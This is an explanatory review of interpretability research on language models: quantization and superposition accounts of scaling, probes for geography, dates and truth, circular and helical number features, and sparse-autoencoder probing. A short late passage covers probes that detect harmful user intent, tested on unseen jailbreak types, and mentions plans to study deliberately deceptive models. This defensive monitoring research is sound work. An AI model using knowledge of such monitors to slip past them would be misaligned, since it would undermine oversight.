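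Ziming Liu, who had co-written the quantization paper, also worked on a rival explanation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapted a toy model from Anthropic to control how much superposition the network used. With little superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the features it ignored, which matches the quantization result.

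With strong superposition, the network represented all the features and the loss came from the overlaps between their directions. When many directions share a space of m dimensions as evenly as possible, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width of the network therefore halves the loss, and this holds for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the measured exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. (This doesn't contradict the 0.083 for Pythia, which measures the loss against the number of parameters instead of the width and doesn't subtract a constant for the part of the loss that no increase in size removes.)

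The superposition account has an advantage here because it predicts its exponent in advance, while the quantization model takes α from the curve it is meant to explain. But the superposition account covers less, since Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on data or training steps, and their toy model lacks the layers where a transformer does most of its computation.

For data, the strongest competitor is a more recent theory from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. They describe it as the first theory to predict such exponents quantitatively for modern language models.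 Their formula closely matched the curves of models they trained on two collections of text. Because it has no free parameters, the match is hard to dismiss as curve-fitting, though two datasets are a small sample.

Despite these competitors, researchers still use the quantization model as a simple framework for other arguments. Two papers from 2026 do this without relying on anyone having found a quantum inside a network. *Olmo Hybrid*, a paper on language model design, uses the model's assumptions to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more tasks with the same parameters and data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* uses it to derive a formula in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many quanta a model learns. The 2023 paper had treated these two limits separately.

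### Can researchers separate one skill from the rest?

For interpretability, whether quanta exist as separate parts matters more than the shape of the curve. In the 2023 paper, Michaud and colleagues wrote that if their hypothesis was correct, understanding a network would mean listing its quanta, which people could perhaps translate into something like code. This resembles Tegmark's plan of extracting a network's algorithms and using them instead of the network. The approach works best if skills are reasonably independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for typically ignoring how skills build on one another. It also notes that the groups of tokens found by such methods often don't correspond to skills a person can interpret.

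Michaud had already tested the assumption himself. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether developers could build a system that is good at one thing but lacks a general model's broad knowledge. Such a system might be cheaper, easier to verify and less dangerous. They changed the old toy task so that an input could activate several subtasks at once. The new version had four basic subtasks, each involving four bits, and a combined subtask involving all sixteen.

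They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on the basic and combined subtasks together, and 27 learned the combined one within 2 billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the combined subtask alone, none learned it. They think training on both probably helps because a network can learn the four basic answers in one layer and then combine them in the next, which is much easier than handling sixteen bits at once. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned much more slowly.

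This contradicts the simple quantization model, in which frequency alone determines the order of learning. The basic and combined subtasks were equally frequent, but the networks learned the basic ones first. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't claim that the effect is as strong in real data. They point out that developers can teach a car to drive itself without first training it on a broad collection of text.

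If broad training is sometimes necessary, the alternative is to train a general network and cut it down. The researchers trained networks on two separate families of subtasks, then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first family's combined skill. After a little more training on that skill, the networks often still had some of the second family's combined skill, so the two skills were entangled. The degree of entanglement depended on the random numbers used to start training. When the researchers trained the network on the wanted skill before removing neurons, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons and the unwanted skill did not come back.

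Their results on a language model were less clear. They removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, then trained what was left on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after some further training, models with parts removed at random did about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least important for Python. At least by this measure, the model had no distinct set of Python neurons that they could keep while removing the rest. They did not check whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities, and they say that a more sophisticated way of choosing parts might work better.

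A network can learn a skill in a distinct step without storing it in a separate part of the network. Sparse autoencoders partly get around this problem, but removing a skill still means dealing with neurons and weights that other skills use. Michaud and colleagues leave open the more basic question of how a general model is organized. If it is mostly a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, it should in principle be possible to move the relevant ones into a smaller system. If its abilities come from a single unified algorithm, a narrow system that matches it even in one field could be much harder to build.

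## How did the group read what language models represent?

Nobody can analyse a language model as completely as a toy model, so Tegmark's group looked for representations of properties that were easy to check, such as the latitude of a city, the truth of a simple statement, the day of the week or the size of a number. Four papers from 2023 to 2025 use much the same method. The researchers fitted a simple shape, such as a line, circle or helix, to the model's activations, then changed part of the model's internals to see how the output responded. Later work has mostly found the same shapes but has revised several of the group's claims about how the models use them.

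### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates, including 39,585 places around the world, 37,539 historical figures, places in New York City, and *New York Times* headlines. They ran each name through models from two open families, Pythia and Meta's larger Llama-2, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token.

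Their probe was a form of linear regression. Let A be a table with one row of activations per name, and Y the table of true coordinates or dates. The probe's weights W are the ones that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. It matters because each Llama-2 activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, enough for a probe to memorise much of its training data.

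The researchers scored the probes by R² on names left out of the training data. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, and 0.36 for places in New York City. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved the predictions, so a straight-line fit was enough to extract most of the information.

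Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with this evidence. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could still place every city at the centre of its country by weighting each feature by that country's coordinates. The map would then come from the probe rather than the model. They therefore trained probes on data with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share was 7% when the country was in the training data and 16% when it was left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geometry.

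They ran their causal tests on single neurons. They found one in Llama-2-7B whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe for release dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a neuron linked to location hurt the model's predictions most in sentences about climate types.

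The paper's abstract claims evidence that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much word statistics alone could predict. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. For the same places and people, averages of these vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. In his own run, Llama-2-7B got 0.87 and 0.78.

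The language model is clearly better, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Giving every place its country's average coordinates yields an R² of at least 0.96, so an R² of 0.91 doesn't require knowing where places are within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static embeddings. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out one country, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

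Another set of static vectors, with one for each Wikipedia article, did better because places or people with the same name, such as Paris or Henry, had separate vectors. It reached 0.79 on coordinates and roughly matched Llama-2-7B on year of death. Llama-2-7B was still more precise about places, with a median error of about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the vectors. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. That seems right to me, and it weakens the main result of the 2023 paper more than it weakens the paper's experiments on neurons.

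Language models may also learn a map by learning statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that such symmetries produce the familiar shapes in word embeddings: a circle for months, a smooth curve for years, and coordinates that a linear probe can read. Their predictions also matched large language models. If the statistics of place names reflect distance, a model that learns those statistics will learn something like a map. Researchers can therefore describe similar findings in very different terms. For example, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) presents signals of time and place in text embeddings as "grounded information about the real world".

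### A direction for truth

Whether a statement is true is harder to infer from which words appear together, because "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" and "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" are both made of ordinary words. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether Llama-2 models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones whatever the topic. They wrote statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger, along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". They kept the statements easy so they could study how the models represent truth rather than how many facts the models had learned.

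The researchers first had to find which part of a statement to read activations from. They gave the model a list of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada for it to label. Then they replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including those at the full stop, pushed the model's answer towards TRUE, so they trained their probes on activations from there.

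The probe is simple. It takes the average activation for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and uses the result as its direction:

θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

Once the data are centred, a statement with activation x gets the score θ·x, and a positive score means "true". The usual alternative, logistic regression, chooses the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that this need not be the direction along which the model represents truth.

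An example in two dimensions shows why. Suppose truth lies along the horizontal axis, and an unrelated feature, such as the length of the statement, lies along the diagonal. Four true statements have activations (5, 3), (−1, −3), (3, −1) and (1, 1). Four false ones have (−5, −3), (1, 3), (−3, 1) and (−1, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so

θ = (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0)

This is the horizontal axis, as it should be. But it misclassifies two of the eight statements, because the unrelated feature has moved a true one to (−1, −3), left of zero, and a false one to (1, 3), right of zero.

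A correction deals with this. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the statements spread out around the average of their own group, and the corrected score is

θ · Σ⁻¹x

In the example, Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere, so Σ⁻¹θ points along (5, −4). The quantity 5x₁ − 4x₂ is positive for all four true statements and negative for all four false ones. The method therefore uses one direction, θ, to represent truth and another, Σ⁻¹θ, to classify statements. The correction suits only new data spread out like the training data, so Marks and Tegmark left it out when they tested a probe on a different dataset.

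Logistic regression uses one direction for both jobs. With enough training it settles on (2, −1) here, which also classifies all eight correctly. But if a researcher moves the average false statement, at (−2, 0), along this direction until the probe gives it the same score as the average true statement, at (2, 0), it ends up at (1.2, −1.6). It misses (2, 0) because the move also changes the unrelated feature.

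In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They transferred less well to statements containing "not". This may be because a model also represents how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in the true statement "Beijing is in China" and in the false statement "Beijing is not in China". Training on statements with and without "not" helped the probes generalize.

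For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label them. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. They trained the probes on statements about cities, with and without "not", and ran the test on statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means directions scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, though it classified the statements about Spanish words about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where difference-of-means scored 0.81 and 0.95 and logistic regression scored 0.61 and 1.00.

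Later studies disagree about how general such directions are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in early layers, probes trained on plain statements can classify those statements almost perfectly but get almost all versions with "not" wrong. The problem goes away in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar reversal in early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, so the finding is mainly a reason to avoid early layers when placing a truth probe.

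*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. It trained probes on different tasks in three newer models and found that most pairs of probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions and failed to transfer. However, it counts directions as "near-orthogonal" if their cosine is below 0.5, which includes directions only a little over 60 degrees apart. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements did carry over to logical variations and question answering, but it includes no causal test.

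The evidence for a shared direction is good for short factual statements in the middle layers of a sufficiently capable model, but mixed for anything broader. The 2023 paper set similar limits. It excluded question answering and deception from its definition of truth and could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", so a probe of this kind is not a lie detector.

The original paper also did not explain why a model trained to predict text would learn such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed an explanation using a toy one-layer transformer. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, working out whether the text so far is accurate helps a model predict what comes next. Their network first memorised individual facts and, much later in training, learned to separate true from false statements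 along a line. They found a pattern consistent with this in ordinary language models.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Language models can represent latitude and truth along one dimension each. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud, Isaac Liao, Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether some features need more than one. The paper involved much of the group.

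They needed a definition first, because any pattern in a plane could be two ordinary features side by side. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the model's inputs. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the list splits into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent,

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

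or the feature is a mixture, in which b stays at zero for some of the inputs while a varies, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. The latitude and longitude of a place might be independent in this way. The breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, would be a mixture. If neither condition holds under any rotation, the feature is irreducible.

A full circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are never independent, however one turns it, because a point at the far right must be at height zero. But seven separate points on a circle, one for each day of the week, fit the definition of a mixture, because a straight line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the points and none of the others. Engels and colleagues used softer versions of both conditions, which measure how close a feature comes to being reducible.

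They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, grouping units that pointed in similar directions and checking what shape each group's activations formed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

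They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it also has the circles.

The intervention replaced one day with another inside the model. They fitted a probe that sends each day's activation to its place on a circle, with day number α at

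(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

In a question asking which day is two days after Monday, they could then move the activation at "Monday" to Thursday's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. If the model reads the day from this plane, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, these changes had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

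Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles were the basic unit of computation for these questions, which suggested that the models add days by turning around the circle, as in the Clock algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. At the last position in the question, it combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the answer's circle doesn't appear there reliably until layers 22 to 25.

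They confirmed this by copying part of an activation from the question about August into an ordinary sum. The 2024 intervention could not have distinguished the two methods, since Saturday is the right answer whether the model turns a circle or adds numbers. In this test the methods predict different results, and the model tended to output 14. The transfers worked more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model output 114 instead, and it never output a month. Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, 63% of the transfers showed that it had the right sum, so its mistake in those cases was in converting the sum to a month. In this model, the circle stores the month in the question and later the answer, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere. Nobody has shown the same for Mistral 7B, the other model used in the 2024 paper's intervention tests.

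A second revision concerns whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had noticed that the days clustered at seven points with nothing in between, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday". Early times moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. The researchers took this as a sign that Mistral 7B represents time continuously.

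*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with exact hours, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The hour did shift the activation around the circle, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are roughly 51 degrees apart, so on a continuous ring the end of a day should lie almost 26 degrees from its middle. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as the hour did. The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely in a direction at right angles to the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure hour hardly changed. An equally large push in the perpendicular direction changed it by one to two hours.

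They also moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly between days. The weekday circle therefore looks more like seven separate states in calendar order than a continuous circle. That makes it a weaker example of an irreducible feature than it seemed in 2024, because continuity would have counted in its favour under the original definition.

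If models don't need the circle for arithmetic, its shape may come from the text. That would explain why GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues perturbed the text's statistics, for instance by removing every sentence that mentions two months together, and found that the months still form a circle. They attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that affects many other words too. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

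### Addition on a helix

The group's work on ordinary numbers came closest to explaining a whole computation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

When the researchers compared activations for different numbers, one part grew roughly in a straight line with the number and another part repeated at regular intervals. They combined the two in a single formula. The activation for the number a is approximately C·B(a), where C is a matrix they fit to the data and B(a) is a list of nine terms:

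a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The straight term and one pair of waves form a helix, like a spring, and four pairs form a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is 7/10 of the way round, in the same place as 7, 17 and 27, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The circle with period 100 and the straight term distinguish 37 from 27.

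To add 25 to 37, a model could run the Clock algorithm on several circles at once, turning each one further. On the circle with period 10, 7/10 of a turn plus 5/10 is a full turn plus 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, 37/100 of a turn plus 25/100 is 62/100. Together, the two circles give 62.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the one their helix formula gave for the right number. They measured how much this raised the model's raw score for the correct answer. The table compares the helix with the whole original activation, with the nine directions in which it varies most (principal components), and with a polynomial that has as many terms as the helix.

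| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserved most of the whole activation's effect. The circles alone scored 6.83, so the linear term added little. But the helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and solving for x, which suggests that those tasks also rely on structure in the activations that the helix doesn't capture.

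The researchers traced the computation through GPT-J's layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers kept about 1% of the model's neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the problems.

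How the MLPs build the new helix remains unexplained. The Clock relies on a trigonometric formula for adding angles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They knew what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but could only guess what happens in between. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer. They suspected its more complicated MLPs were the reason, and acknowledged that the Clock might be one of several methods working together.

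Later work has helped most in understanding Llama. When Feucht and colleagues studied months and weekdays in the same model, they found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary numbers rather than a cycle of seven or twelve. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do addition for numbers, hours, days and months. These neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. The results support the view that Llama computes with number circles, though they weaken the case that it computes with weekday circles.

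*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the helix account of how language models add alongside evidence that models store numbers digit by digit, with separate neurons for each decimal place. The accounts may partly overlap, since a circle with period 10 is a way to store the last digit. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether these waves appear depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied read each number up to 99 as a single token. They noted that a model such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, must need some additional method.

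### What interventions add to a probe

Without a baseline that predicts the same labels by other means, it is hard to say how much of a probe's success comes from anything the language model has computed. Barenholtz made the same comparison for emotions, because Sofroniew and colleagues had found directions for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had found these directions using short stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion, so that the directions would reflect the concept and not the word. On stories written to the same instructions, averaged static word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still mention arrests and lost jobs, which tend to appear near that word.

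Static word vectors can't account for a successful intervention, but an intervention can still succeed when the direction it uses represents something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, it did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Yet when they added its difference-of-means direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false statements about Spanish words, it had 70% of the full effect in making the model call them true, about the same as a probe trained on number comparisons. They suggest this happened because the true statements about Spanish words were also the likely ones. A dataset in which truth and likelihood weren't correlated would have been better for the causal test.

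Interventions also tend to push a model into unusual states. Feucht and colleagues had to make their number waves ten times as strong as normal to steer the answers, and they acknowledge that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Engels and colleagues averaged away everything outside the weekday plane because the model might keep other copies of the day that would interfere. Their result shows that the plane can determine the answer when it is the only source of information left, but not how much the model relies on the plane when any other copies are present.

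Controls can rule out some of these problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a scrambled order and found that it had no causal effect, so their original result wasn't just due to a formula flexible enough to fit anything. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their time neuron with nine others from the same layer, but they didn't move a city's activation along the latitude direction and then ask the model about the city's climate, neighbours or distance from another place. That experiment would test the map much more directly than another probe.

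## What did the group share with Google DeepMind's interpretability team?

While still students at MIT, Josh Engels and Subhash Kantamneni worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a project under Neel Nanda, which they joined through MATS. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then the most fashionable tool in the field, help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs mostly don't help.

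The two students, both Tegmark's, led the work and wrote the paper. Nanda was the main senior author and set the direction, while Tegmark and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of Nanda's team, advised. The project probably owed more to Google DeepMind's supervision than to Tegmark's.

### Do SAEs make better probes?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE against the right answers. They had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuild activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that a method that improves understanding should also improve results on a real task that is hard to fake, and they chose probing as that task.

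There was good reason to expect SAEs to help. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on twenty examples can find many directions that separate those examples by chance. If an SAE has isolated the relevant concept in one or a few units, a probe that reads only those units has fewer chance patterns to fit.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and SAEs that Nanda's team had already released for it. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran it through the SAE. For each unit i, they then computed

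| mean of fᵢ over positive examples − mean of fᵢ over negative examples |

They kept the 16 or 128 units with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

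With so many SAEs and settings to try, one of them will beat the baselines on the test data by luck, so the researchers picked the best method for each task on separate validation data and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. They called this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

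With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an SAE loses some information and an ordinary probe works well when data are plentiful. SAEs were expected to do better under the harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
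|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

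The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and was therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

One failure under distribution shift has a clear explanation. A single SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the unit responded most strongly in English and not at all in French. A person reading the unit's description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

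Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain the difference. Anthropic's researchers had used the whole prompt, taking each unit's highest value at any token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline could still read only the last token. They therefore built a probe that also reads the whole prompt:

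score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v measures how much evidence that token provides. The weights aₜ sum to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations lie further along a second learned direction, q. Adding this "attention probe" to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the project, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write that they repeatedly found results that looked promising for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when they searched harder for a good baseline. They say they "really wanted SAEs to win", and an earlier write-up had been more positive.

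SAEs did best at finding mistakes in datasets. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE unit repeatedly responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. The vote of three language models differed from the label on a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked. The researchers also found the problem by examining logistic regression's errors, but on the mislabelled sentences, the SAE unit matched the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did.

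The paper covers only one use of SAEs, which it describes as a single data point. It also compares eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### The part an SAE leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied what SAEs miss by examining the remainder, x − x′ (the activation minus the SAE's copy of it). They thanked Eric Michaud and three other people for comments. None of the four co-wrote the Google DeepMind team's SAE posts, so the group's interest in the limits of SAEs seems to predate the joint project.

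The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be small and still contain the information a probe needs. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first number represents the topic of a prompt and the second represents whether the user means harm. An SAE that reconstructs it as (10, 0) captures about 99% of its squared length but loses all the information about harm.

Google DeepMind's team found a milder version of this in practice. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on activations with probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of those activations. Using the reconstructions lowered the score by only 0.0018 on test prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts.

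More recent work raises doubts about the part of the activations that SAEs do reconstruct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

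### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task that matters for safety, recognising when a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including types of jailbreak not in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on these new prompts. A probe using a single SAE unit couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 units could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

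A linear probe found a useful direction and the SAE did not, but the researchers could not tell whether the SAEs were at fault. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even an ideal SAE would not provide one. Or it may have the concept and the SAE may have failed to learn it.

As at MIT, the SAEs did help to find a fault in the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the units that best separated them from the harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. The team removed this and other clues before training its final probes. The linear probe also benefited from this clean-up, which Smith and colleagues note makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs.

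In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. It planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several and to spend more time comparing models, studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

Smith and colleagues describe the two projects as parallel, although the MIT students' paper had come out in February, a month earlier. They say that their own probing results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cite the students' paper and other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. In the discussion that followed, a team member added known defects of SAEs, such as missing features, to the reasons for the decision.

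The projects ran in parallel but were not independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both, and both tested the idea that a few interpretable units should generalise better than a dense probe. The agreement between their results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. But Google DeepMind had tested only one task, and the students' 113 datasets gave it a reason to think that the result was not limited to harmful prompts.

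### Discovery and classification

Samuel Marks, who had worked with Tegmark on truth directions, disagreed with the team's conclusions from its experiments. In the replies to the post, he argued that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. In his view, the experiments tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

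Marks also objected to treating the linear probe as a competing interpretability method. A researcher who uses a probe only to classify prompts learns nothing about the model from the probe's direction. If such a probe performs best, he said, the result should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, or at least in its usefulness for that task.

Marks preferred a test in which a person reads the descriptions of the units and discards the irrelevant ones. In his earlier work on circuits, he had used this approach on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Removing the gender-related units required no new data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Marks accepted that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made the example less impressive.

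Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale. They took the eight most useful units for each of three tasks, then had one language model describe them and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant unit raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. These results give little support to Marks's proposal, but they don't settle the matter, since three tasks are very few and a language model did the ranking instead of a person.

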